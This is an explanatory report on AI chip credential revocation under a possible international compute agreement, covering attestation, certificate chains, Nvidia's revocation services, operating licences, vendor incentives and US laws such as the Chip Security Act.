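# Who may revoke AI chip credentials under an international compute agreement

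## What does revoking an AI chip's credentials do?

Large AI systems run on specialised chips, many of which carry a secret key that they can use to prove what they are. The key and the certificate that vouches for it make up the chip's device credential. Thieves can copy keys, and firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) can have security flaws, so someone has to be able to cancel credentials. Revocation is a signed declaration that a certificate or key should no longer be trusted. Several researchers have proposed international agreements on computing power that would rest partly on such credentials, so that states could check each other's AI development without reading each other's code. No such agreement exists yet. Under one, whoever could revoke credentials could exclude a party that cheated, and might also be able to discredit a rival's computers or, in some designs,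 switch them off.

Suppose two countries have agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, and every data-centre chip regularly sends the other country a signed report of where it is and which firmware it runs. If a laboratory in one country takes a chip apart and reads out its secret key, any computer that holds the key can sign reports that look exactly like those from a compliant chip in a declared building. The laboratory can use these reports to hide a cluster from the other country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack on location checks, in which an owner who can load the key onto another chip has that chip answer from a place where the original is not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security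 issue for remote location reports.

How much the laboratory gains from a stolen key depends on how the other side tracks chip identities. If the other side keeps a register and notices when two reports arrive under one identity, each stolen key can cover only one chip at a time, so hiding a thousand chips takes a thousand keys. If it checks only that each report comes from some genuine chip, one key may cover the whole cluster. In both cases, the other side has to learn that the key has leaked and stop accepting reports signed with it.

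### Keys, certificates and attestation

The laboratory's stolen key is the private half of a key pair. This private key, *sk*, is a long secret number, and the matching public key, *pk*, is a number that anyone may have. The chip uses *sk* to compute a signature on a message *m*, written *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with *pk* can then run a test, Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which comes out true only if the signer held *sk* and nobody has altered the message since. The scheme is secure as long as no one can work out *sk* from *pk*. But the test shows only that the signer had the private key, so forgeries made with a stolen copy pass just as the chip's own signatures do.

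A public key does not identify its owner, so it is paired with a certificate, a short signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip with a particular serial number. The key that signed the certificate has its own certificate, and so on up to the root key, on which trust in the whole chain depends. On Nvidia's data-centre chips, the chain has five certificates. A verifier, who checks the chip's report and decides whether to believe it, needs only the root's public key in advance to test each link. This is convenient but fragile, because anyone who obtains a signing key in the middle of the chain can issue certificates for any number of chips, including chips that do not exist.

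Attestation puts the chain to use. It is a signed report in which a chip proves its identity and the firmware it runs, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware and signs it together with the random number.
3. The verifier checks the signature, then each certificate up to the root, then whether the fingerprint matches the reference value for approved firmware.
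4. The verifier asks whether anyone has revoked a certificate in the chain.

Revoking an AI chip's credentials changes an entry in a record that the verifier consults at the last step of verification. Nvidia's *API Documentation*, for example, describes an online service where anyone can look up the current status of a device certificate. No message goes to the chip, and its signatures remain mathematically valid. Revocation therefore affects only verifiers who consult the record and accept the authority of whoever signed the entry.

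### A failed check, a lost proof, a stopped chip

Talk of "revoking a chip" runs together three results of very different weight.

The mildest effect of revoking a chip's credentials, already possible today, is that the chip fails attestation but keeps computing. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user whose chip fails the check because of a revoked certificate stop using the device or software and get a replacement. An owner who doesn't need to prove anything to anyone can ignore that advice, but an owner whose customers want proof stands to lose. Confidential computing, a mode that isolates data and code while the chip is working on them, depends on attestation, which Nvidia describes as the gatekeeper to that mode. A cloud company that rents out chips for work on medical records could therefore lose business over a revoked certificate, while a military laboratory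 that trains its own models in its own building might not notice.

Under an agreement that relies on attestation, the same failed check deprives the owner of its proof of compliance. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets the other side verify the entries. The data centre then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. If the register depends on attestation, hours on a revoked chip count as unexplained.

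If 10,000 chips lost their credentials and each could sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above that level. By then, an owner whose chips were sound all along would appear to have had enough computing capacity to train a large model in secret. The owner could still show its innocence through physical inspection, which Scher and Thiergart emphasise can often replace technical methods. But it would have to let foreign inspectors into the building, and much of the appeal of attestation is that it spares states this intrusion. This second effect is hypothetical until an agreement exists.

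Neither of these effects stops a chip. Revocation can do that only if the chip needs an operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which it shuts down or slows down. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out an early and influential version of this idea. CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it found up-to-date firmware and, where the rules called for one, a current licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS aimed this at owners who had acquired chips in breach of export controls and users who refused a legally required check. It listed enforcing international agreements among the later applications.

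O'Gara and colleagues divide such a system into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The meter counts a proxy for use, such as the chip's clock cycles, and the licence permits a set amount. Once the chip has used that amount, the throttle stops the chip or limits its capacity until a new licence arrives. Each licence names a single chip and carries a number that rises with every issue, so the owner cannot share a licence between chips or use it twice. The chip detects counterfeits by checking each licence's signature against the licence provider's public key, which is stored in memory that the owner cannot alter.

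Under licensing, the chip checks a signature made by an outsider, whereas in attestation an outsider checks a signature made by the chip. The laboratory that extracted a device key can forge attestation reports but not licences, because the licence provider's private key was never inside the chip. Likewise, a body could have the power to revoke certificates but not to stop a chip. Revoking a certificate stops a chip only if the licence provider requires a valid attestation for renewal, and then only when the current licence runs out.

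Licences are made to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes non-renewal, the withholding of the next licence, as the only reliable remote off switch.

Intel already sells hardware licences that unlock certain functions of its chips, under the name Intel On Demand. Such licences are still only a proposal for AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues described the research on them as nascent. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could build adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. It also warned that commercial versions of the underlying technology are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, such as the laboratory in the example.

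### What an agreement would contain

An international compute agreement would limit what states may do with AI chips and give each party a way to check on the others. Scher and Thiergart describe three things the parties might want to verify: where the chips are, that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and that the results of a model evaluation come from the real model. Locating chips starts with a count, based on declarations and inspections or on monitoring of the factories. After that, either cameras and inspectors monitor the chips or the chips report their own locations. Most of the methods in their November 2024 survey still needed years of research and development.

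If the parties relied on remote reports, they would also have to settle which root keys each party accepts, who may sign a revocation and on what grounds, and how an owner can contest one. In-person inspections do not raise these questions, and the proposals offer little detail on them. O'Gara and colleagues list the issuing of licences among their open questions and call it primarily a matter of policy. Petrie and colleagues mention options ranging from a single government signing to requiring signatures from all or most of a group of governments.

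The consent of the United States and China would matter most, and their talks in late 2026 have stayed well short of an agreement on revocation. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that a three-day summit in Washington in September ended without major breakthroughs, though the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they planned to use that dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Such a channel would help with revocation, since a state that discovers that a signing key has been stolen has to be able to tell the other quickly. But the announcement doesn't give either state a say over the other's chips.

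Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities can rent in overseas data centres. As of early December, neither government had announced a limit on computing power or any arrangement for chip credentials. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

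### Grounds for revocation

An agreement would have to specify the good reasons for revoking a chip's credentials. These reasons differ in how many chips with nothing wrong with them a revocation also affects, and in whether the owner can fix the problem.

An extracted device key is the simplest case. The remedy is to revoke one certificate, which affects one chip, and that chip's owner is often the party that extracted the key. Detecting the extraction is harder. A copied key leaves no trace in the reports it signs, and the verifier's only evidence may be two reports under one identity from places too far apart for a single chip to have sent both. Petrie and colleagues would rather prevent extraction with a sealed enclosure that wipes the chip's private key when it detects tampering. The chip then can't attest, and nobody has to decide whether to revoke its certificate. They also keep the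 tamper response separate from the processor that handles outside communication, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Someone who steals a signing key can certify chips that do not exist, or certify a key on an ordinary computer as belonging to a genuine chip. Revoking the signing key's certificate stops this, but it also invalidates the credentials of every uncompromised chip whose certificate chain runs through it, until someone with an uncompromised key issues new certificates. If a root key is stolen, there is no higher certificate to revoke, so each verifier has to remove the root from its own list of trusted keys. The verifier then also rejects every certificate that depends on that root.

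An owner can usually recover from a firmware revocation by installing another version. Nvidia can already revoke versions of its driver or firmware, and in its guide it tells users to switch to one it has not revoked. The proposals would leave users less choice. In CNAS's design, the security module could block a chip whose firmware is out of date, and Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring updates at regular intervals, such as every three months. But if a firmware flaw has already let someone read out the device key, an update does not help, because the copied key remains valid until somebody revokes its certificate.

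Chips that have gone missing may still have sound keys and send true reports. The problem is that the wrong people have the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets. It also describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that, as introduced, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

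Revoking a smuggled chip's certificate achieves little by itself, because the smuggler does not want to attest and the chip still computes without a certificate. Withholding an operating licence would hurt the smuggler, which is why O'Gara and colleagues give theft and onward re-export as a reason for licences. Of the grounds for revocation, a missing chip is also the one most easily drawn into a political quarrel, because it concerns who holds the chip rather than whether its reports are true. Regulators may also wrongly conclude that a chip is missing. Remote location checks estimate distance from the time a chip takes to respond, so network congestion can make a chip harder to locate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as being in a forbidden location when measurements cannot rule that out, and they list the rate of false positives as an open problem.

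### Revoking sound chips and missing compromised ones

Whoever applies these grounds can wrongly revoke a sound chip's credentials or fail to revoke a compromised chip's. Better evidence reduces both errors. If the evidence stays the same, a stricter standard of proof means fewer sound chips lose their credentials but more compromised chips keep theirs.

Compromised chips are presumably rare, so revoking a sound chip's credentials by mistake is more common than one might expect. If 100 chips in a million are compromised, and a test catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one sound chip in a thousand, it will flag about 1,090 chips, of which about 1,000 are sound. Revoking credentials based on that test alone would be wrong about eleven times in twelve. Yet failing to revoke compromised credentials can do more harm, especially if they include a signing key that could be used to vouch for a whole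 hidden data centre.

A simple rule shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a chip is compromised, *W* the cost of revoking it if it is sound, and *M* the cost of leaving it alone if it is compromised. Revoking has the lower expected cost when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a missed compromise does nine times as much harm as a wrongful revocation, a probability of compromise just over 10% is enough to justify revoking. If the wrongful revocation does nine times as much harm, the probability has to reach 90%. The harm from a wrongful revocation, *W*, depends on which of the three effects revocation has. A failed check that an inspector can clear up in a week does much less harm than an idle data centre, so the same evidence may justify revoking a certificate but fall far short of justifying the refusal of a licence.

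In practice, the parties will not agree on the harm from a wrongful revocation (*W*) or a missed compromise (*M*), because the two errors harm different parties. After a wrongful revocation, the host state, where the chips run, loses computing time and comes under suspicion. A missed compromise harms the other parties, whom the hidden cluster threatens. Even if everyone is honest and looks at the same evidence, the host state will tend to ask for near-certainty, while its rival will tend to act on suspicion. Dishonesty is also hard to detect, because a government that wants to cripple a competitor can present a revocation as caution, and one that is shielding its own laboratory can present a refusal to revoke as a demand for proof.

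## What can the chip vendor revoke today?

Nvidia alone already decides whether to revoke its chips' credentials. It issues the device credentials, runs the service that reports whether they are still valid, and publishes the reference values for approved firmware. It can therefore make any of its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) that support attestation fail the check, but it says it cannot stop them from computing.

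### From the root key to the chip

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside security analysis of Nvidia's H100 GPU, traces the chain of five certificates between an individual GPU and Nvidia's root key. The manufacturer burns a secret number, the device identity key, into fuses in the GPU's silicon. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia's root key certifies a "model" authority, which certifies a "provisioner", which certifies the identity key of one particular GPU.

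The GPU makes the fifth certificate itself. It combines its fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the device identity key. The attestation key then signs the reports. A thief who has extracted the device identity key can certify any number of new attestation keys, so revoking one of them would not stop the thief. The vendor has to revoke the device identity certificate or one above it in the chain. The verifier's status checks begin at the device identity certificate.

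The higher the revoked certificate stands, the more chips fail with it. How many depends on how Nvidia divides the work among its authorities, and on this point its documents are clearer about switches than about GPUs. Nvidia (2026) sets out where it keeps the signing keys for its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs within a rack:

| Level | GPU | Switch tray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root certificate | Company-wide root, managed by an internal Nvidia service |
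| 2 | Model certificate | Intermediate authority kept at Nvidia's headquarters |
| 3 | Provisioner certificate | Several authorities at the provisioning facilities |
| 4 | Device identity certificate for a key fused into the GPU | Certificate for an attestation key held in a separate security chip |
| 5 | Attestation certificate, signed by the GPU | None |

Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four third-level authorities for one switch tray, numbered as high as 17. Splitting the work among several authorities limits the damage if someone steals one facility's signing key, because Nvidia can revoke that authority without affecting devices certified elsewhere. The GPU's provisioner certificate may well serve the same purpose, but the descriptions of the GPU chain do not place the keys at particular sites.

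Switch trays also have a second key, certified by the security chip's maker rather than by Nvidia. This key proves ownership of the security chip but cannot sign attestation reports. For another family of security components in Nvidia's network devices, every certificate leads back to an Nvidia root, and Nvidia does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. An owner who distrusts Nvidia's root therefore cannot simply have another authority certify the same component.

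### How a revocation reaches a verifier

Nvidia's API documentation includes a sample exchange from September 2024 in which a verifier submits a certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer, which can be "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer in the sample is "good". The service produced it at 05:56 on 11 September and was due to have newer information by 05:56 the next day. The certificate comes from the branch that signs reference values for the H100's chip design, so the 24-hour interval may not apply to device certificates.

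Suppose Nvidia had revoked that certificate at 06:30 on 11 September. A verifier that sent a new query at 07:00 could have detected the revocation, while one that had stored the earlier answer could have kept accepting the certificate for more than 23 hours. A dishonest owner who controlled the verifier's network connection could also have replayed the old "good" answer. To prevent replay, the verifier can send a fresh random number that the answer must repeat, as in attestation itself. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a reference list of the results a verifier receives, includes a field for this check, although the sample query omits the random number.

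The same list has a field for the reason behind a revocation and a special warning for one reason, "CERT_HOLD". In the general standard for certificates, a hold is a revocation that the issuer can later lift, so Nvidia already has a way to mark a credential as doubtful without revoking it permanently. But a hold lasts until the issuer lifts it, so the burden of getting it lifted falls on the owner. A suspension would end by itself unless somebody confirmed it, which would put the burden on whoever wants the chip to stay under suspicion.

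All this relies on the key that signs the status answers. In the sample, Nvidia appears as both the holder and the issuer of that key's certificate, which is valid for three years. A standard marker exempts the certificate from revocation checks, because otherwise the verifier would have to check the status service's own certificate, then the certificate used to sign that answer, and so on. As a result, someone who stole the key could answer "good" for revoked certificates from the same authority until the key's certificate expired.

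### Why a local verifier still depends on Nvidia

A cloud company or a foreign government that runs the verifier on its own machines still depends on Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a mode in which the verifier makes the comparison locally but fetches the revocation status and the reference values from Nvidia's cloud services.

Using another company's attestation service does little to reduce the dependence on Nvidia either. Intel sells a service that covers Nvidia's GPUs, but by default it sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia to be judged (Intel 2026). If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result. Intel can instead use a local verifier, which does not need Nvidia to judge each report but still gets its revocation status and reference values from Nvidia.

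Nvidia can make attestation fail in two ways. It can revoke a certificate in the device's chain, or it can act on the reference values, which are signed files listing the expected fingerprints for each version of the driver and firmware. If Nvidia revokes the certificate behind one of these files, or stops supplying the file, every GPU running that version fails the check even though its device credential is still valid. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, describes a single public service that supplies these files for GPUs, network cards and switches. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a separate three-level chain, with its own root, for signing the reference values for network devices.

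Revoking certificates is much better suited to targeting a particular customer or country than withdrawing a reference value. Given a list of serial numbers, Nvidia could revoke the certificates of one customer's GPUs and nobody else's. Withdrawing a reference value affects everyone on the same firmware version, so it would single out a country only if that country's chips ran firmware that others did not. It is also easier to recover from, since switching to another version usually restores a valid result.

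Letting certificates expire is a less visible form of the second method. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, so the device credential effectively lasts until someone revokes it. The certificates behind the driver and firmware reference values expire in October and December 2027, so those values need periodic renewal. If Nvidia let one lapse, GPUs on that version would fail attestation even though nobody had revoked anything.

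Nvidia lists separate error codes for a revoked certificate, an unknown certificate and a failure to reach the status service, but its remote verifier returns an empty result in all three cases. An outage, or a decision to stop serving a customer, would therefore have the same immediate consequence as a revocation, although the logs would differ. Intel warns that users who do not supply an Nvidia access key have no guarantee of availability. Nvidia also requires a commercial licence from anyone who builds its attestation software into a paid service, which gives it contractual leverage too.

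Customers can partly avoid relying on Nvidia's live status check. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system that stores revocation data and reference values on the customer's premises, including at sites with no internet connection. It removes the need for live contact, but customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it, and the stored data goes out of date unless they refresh it. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* shows that a programmer can also point the status check at a different web address. This changes who delivers the answer, but replacing Nvidia's judgement would also require changing whose signature the verifier accepts.

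### What an owner can do about a revocation

Nvidia advises replacing a device that fails because of a revoked certificate, whichever certificate in the chain was revoked. Taken literally, this advice applies even if the GPU has nothing wrong with it but its provisioner lost a signing key. In its guide, Nvidia does not offer a new certificate for the same chip or say who pays for the replacement. An owner who thinks the revocation is a mistake can report it on the attestation software's public issue tracker.

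Companies that issue certificates normally have a certificate policy that sets out who may request a revocation and on what grounds. Nvidia has a page for such policies on the portal of its Device Identity Services, which certifies the company's devices. Its technical guides for owners and verifiers explain how to detect a revocation but not how to request or appeal one. Whatever the terms of the policy, Nvidia wrote them and can presumably change them. A state that relied on these certificates to prove its compliance would want rules that Nvidia could not change alone.

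An agreement that left revocation to vendors would have to deal with several companies under at least two governments. AMD has a chain comparable to Nvidia's for its EPYC server processors. A company root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key for each chip, and AMD publishes a revocation list. EPYC processors are general-purpose, though, and the arrangement for AMD's AI chips could differ. Google has run most of its own AI chips in its own data centres, where it is both vendor and owner. Huawei's Ascend chips are outside Nvidia's chain, so Nvidia could not revoke credentials in a Chinese cluster built from them.

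### "No kill switches", and compulsory location checks

Nvidia has publicly opposed any power to turn chips off. In August 2025, it wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) described the statement as a response to some policymakers' proposals for remote controls on exported chips. Nvidia argued mainly that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to take over. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It did not object to optional software that the user controls.

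Nvidia was later more specific, telling Reuters that no feature in its GPUs allows the company or a remote actor to disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. This claim fits what is known of Nvidia's attestation system, since a GPU with a revoked certificate keeps computing.

Outsiders cannot fully check the claim, because much of the design is secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports a scan of the H100's control registers, the small memory locations through which software controls the chip. The scan found 1,042 fields that still returned values in confidential mode, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain what they were for. The finding suggests how much a foreign government would have to take on trust, though it is not evidence of a hidden switch.

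Nvidia's argument about single points of failure also applies, though less strongly, to its own root key. Someone who controlled that key could not stop a GPU from running but could certify fake GPUs as genuine, and verifiers today have no second authority to check with.

Nvidia has also become better able to locate its chips. In December 2025, it described a monitoring service for data-centre GPUs as optional and repeated that the hardware contained no tracking technology or kill switches. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia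 will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, and it has created a global intelligence and national security team whose members come from government.

Nvidia set out this reporting requirement without stating a penalty for a failed check, but the requirement still makes revocation more serious. Nvidia says the integrity checks in Fleet Intelligence use its attestation service and reference values, so a revoked certificate could show up in a US export audit. A provider in Malaysia, for example, could then no longer ignore a revocation just because no customer had asked for proof. A record linking serial numbers to locations is also what someone would need to revoke the chips in one country without revoking those elsewhere. Nvidia has announced no plan to do this, and having the data would not settle whether the US government could order it.

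### Should the vendor keep this power?

The best argument for leaving revocation with the vendor is that it knows the chips. For example, technicians can repair some of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, by blowing fuses to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. The GPU then works normally, but the repair changes the hardware measurements it reports, and several older drivers did not recognise the new values. Sound GPUs therefore failed attestation with the same kind of mismatch error that tampering might cause. Nvidia explained in an advisory that these failures were not a security problem, told users to install a newer driver, and suggested that they refer their security teams to the advisory.

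A foreign inspector who saw only the failed reports could easily have taken them for signs of tampering. A committee of governments would still have had to ask Nvidia, which had the repair records and could write the new driver. Nvidia also has a working status service and can sign a revocation without negotiating with anybody, which matters when a thief is already using a key. But the episode also shows how much everyone else depends on the vendor's word, since the innocent explanation came from the company that made the change and a rival government would have had little means of confirming it.

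The main argument against leaving revocation to the vendor is that the vendor has reasons to avoid it. Returns are expensive, and Nvidia says it introduced the memory repair partly to reduce unnecessary ones. A revocation that follows Nvidia's own guide causes returns, and may require the company to admit that it lost a key or shipped a flawed design.

The rule for weighing the two kinds of error comes out differently when the vendor applies it to its own accounts. Let *R* be what the vendor pays for revoking, in replacements and lost reputation, and let *L* be what it expects to lose itself if it leaves a real compromise alone. As before, *p* is the probability that the chips are compromised. A wrongful revocation does its harm only if the chips are sound, but the vendor pays *R* either way. It gains by revoking only when *pL* > *R*, that is, when

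*p* > *R* / *L*.

If *R*, the vendor's cost of revoking a key, is larger than *L*, its loss from staying silent about a stolen one, then even certainty that the key was stolen gives the vendor no financial reason to revoke it. Suppose a thief may have copied the signing key behind 50,000 GPUs that cost $30,000 each. Replacing them all would cost $1.5 billion, so a vendor that had to bear that cost would benefit from revoking the key only if it expected to lose even more by staying silent. *L* does not include the danger that a hidden cluster poses to other countries, unless a law or an agreement makes the vendor pay for it.

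This picture is exaggerated in some respects. A vendor might find a way to issue new certificates to the existing chips, which would be far cheaper than replacing them, or leave its customers to pay. It also relies on its attestation to sell confidential computing, and might lose customers if they discovered that it had concealed the theft of a key. These pressures are probably enough to make the vendor act on an ordinary firmware flaw, which an update can fix and outside researchers may publish anyway. They are weakest when the vendor has lost control of one of its own signing keys and believes that nobody else knows.

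Vendors do lose keys. In early 2022, hackers broke into Nvidia and took a reported terabyte of data, including two of the company's software-signing certificates. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reported that attackers were soon using them to make malicious programs look genuine. Those certificates were not used to identify GPUs, and the theft became public almost at once. If someone secretly stole GPU keys from a provisioning facility, Nvidia would have to decide, on evidence that only it had, whether to discredit thousands of its own products.

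The vendor's incentives reverse when chips are smuggled. It owes the smuggler no replacement, has no fault to admit, and may please its government by revoking the certificates. A vendor acting alone is therefore likely to revoke too slowly after its own mistakes, and may revoke too quickly when a customer in an unfriendly country is to blame. An agreement would need to give another party at least the right to see the vendor's evidence and to demand a revocation the vendor would rather avoid.

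## Could the vendor's government use revocation against a rival?

The United States could probably make Nvidia stop serving a rival's data centres, and might be able to make it revoke their certificates. Existing law is much better suited to forbidding a company to supply something than to ordering it to sign something. For now, either order would do limited damage, since a GPU that fails attestation keeps computing. But if chips needed licences to operate, a ban on supplying those licences would eventually stop every such chip in the rival's country.

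### How a government can compel a vendor

Export controls are the most obvious tool. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department can require an export licence for controlled goods, software or technology, and then refuse to grant one. It can impose this requirement in a private letter to a single company, without first publishing a rule. On 9 April 2025, for example, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits. The public learned of this within a week, because Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion and had to tell its investors. A letter about certificates might stay private for longer, because certificates bring in little revenue by themselves.

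Commerce could use the same power to stop Nvidia from sending firmware updates to a particular country. Under a licensing system, it could try to treat each operating licence as controlled software or technology. Because these licences expire, blocking new ones would eventually shut the chips down without anyone signing a revocation. An order to revoke certificates fits export law less well, since Nvidia would be changing its own records and exporting nothing.

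Congress is considering a similar restriction on equipment that customers have bought and installed. The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking machines, would require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). An earlier draft would have banned this servicing entirely.

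Sanctions law may give the government broader power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, after declaring an emergency, block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The act also lets the president "direct and compel", and government lawyers could cite those words to justify ordering a revocation. But sanctions normally forbid dealings rather than require action, so the vendor would have grounds to challenge such an order.

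US courts have never settled whether the government can force a company to use its signing key. In February 2016, a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the phone of a dead attacker in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write and sign a version of its operating system without the usual limits on guessing the passcode. It refused and challenged the order, and the government dropped the case the next month after someone else unlocked the phone. A vendor ordered to sign a revocation could make many of Apple's arguments, but if the government claimed an emergency, the vendor might have to comply before making them.

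Some governments can also give such orders in secret. Britain can order a company to remove a protection from its product and forbid it to reveal the order. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in February 2025, after The Washington Post reported that the company had received such an order. US secrecy powers mostly concern the collection of information. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret, so a country that bought Huawei's chips would have a similar worry about secret orders from the Chinese government.

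A mass revocation would be hard to keep secret, because owners would see their chips fail attestation. But the government could hide the reason. The vendor might say it suspected that a key had been stolen, and a foreign owner would have little way to prove otherwise.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the US bill that deals most directly with chips after their sale. Michigan congressman Huizenga offered a full version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The options include on-site audits, periodic attestations by a trusted company that all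 the chips are accounted for, and remote location checks. Commerce would not have to require a location check that needs new hardware.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the Chip Security Act would allow remote disabling. The text in Huizenga's amendment would not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but it would not prohibit one either. It bars anyone from reading the Act as *directing* Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, goes further than this text when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The same list of provisos preserves every other enforcement power that Commerce or another agency has, including any power the government may have under another law to order remote disabling.

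Critics have overstated this risk, at least for Huizenga's amendment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to a passage in the Senate bill that would have had officials study ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center argued that vendors would in effect be installing a kill switch. The amendment has no such study and instead asks Commerce to examine how to prevent people from tampering with or disabling chips.

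Commerce would also have to study any other method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", and could later require enhanced mechanisms on new exports. A future commerce secretary could argue that operating licences qualify, since they prevent unauthorised use. Nvidia could reply that Congress wanted to know where chips were and deliberately did not ask for control over them. The text doesn't clearly settle the argument.

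The more immediate concern for revocation is the information Commerce could collect under the Act. It could keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require the designer and others in the supply chain to provide the details. Like the data from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, this record would let a government single out one country's chips for revocation. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. "Destinations of concern" include the countries under a US arms embargo and any other country the secretary adds.

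Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce should have to keep the record, because it could be very useful for verifying a treaty. That seems right, but a treaty partner would want to know who else could see the record and what they could do with it. Rehman also quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, under which the final rule had to require someone to inform Commerce whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June version, the rule "may" include this duty. If it does, and if the location check relies on attestation, revoking a chip's certificate could itself trigger a report of possible smuggling.

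The Act has broad support and may soon be law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Sen. Banks's office, said in July that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include it. The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the final package, which Faisal describes as the last approval needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. But as of 4 December the leaders had yet to release the combined text, so the proviso on kill switches could still change.

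### Suppliers that cut off their customers in 2025

Nobody has yet used chip credentials this way, but American technology companies have cut off foreign customers for political reasons. The best-known case began on 6 February 2025, when President Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of American and Israeli personnel. The sanctions first targeted Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, and barred Americans from providing services to him. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

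Microsoft describes a narrower suspension than many retellings do. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June that Microsoft had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. The company told The New York Times that it had suspended Khan's email in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges that month, Microsoft left their accounts running. It did not announce that year that it had restored Khan's account. In October, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

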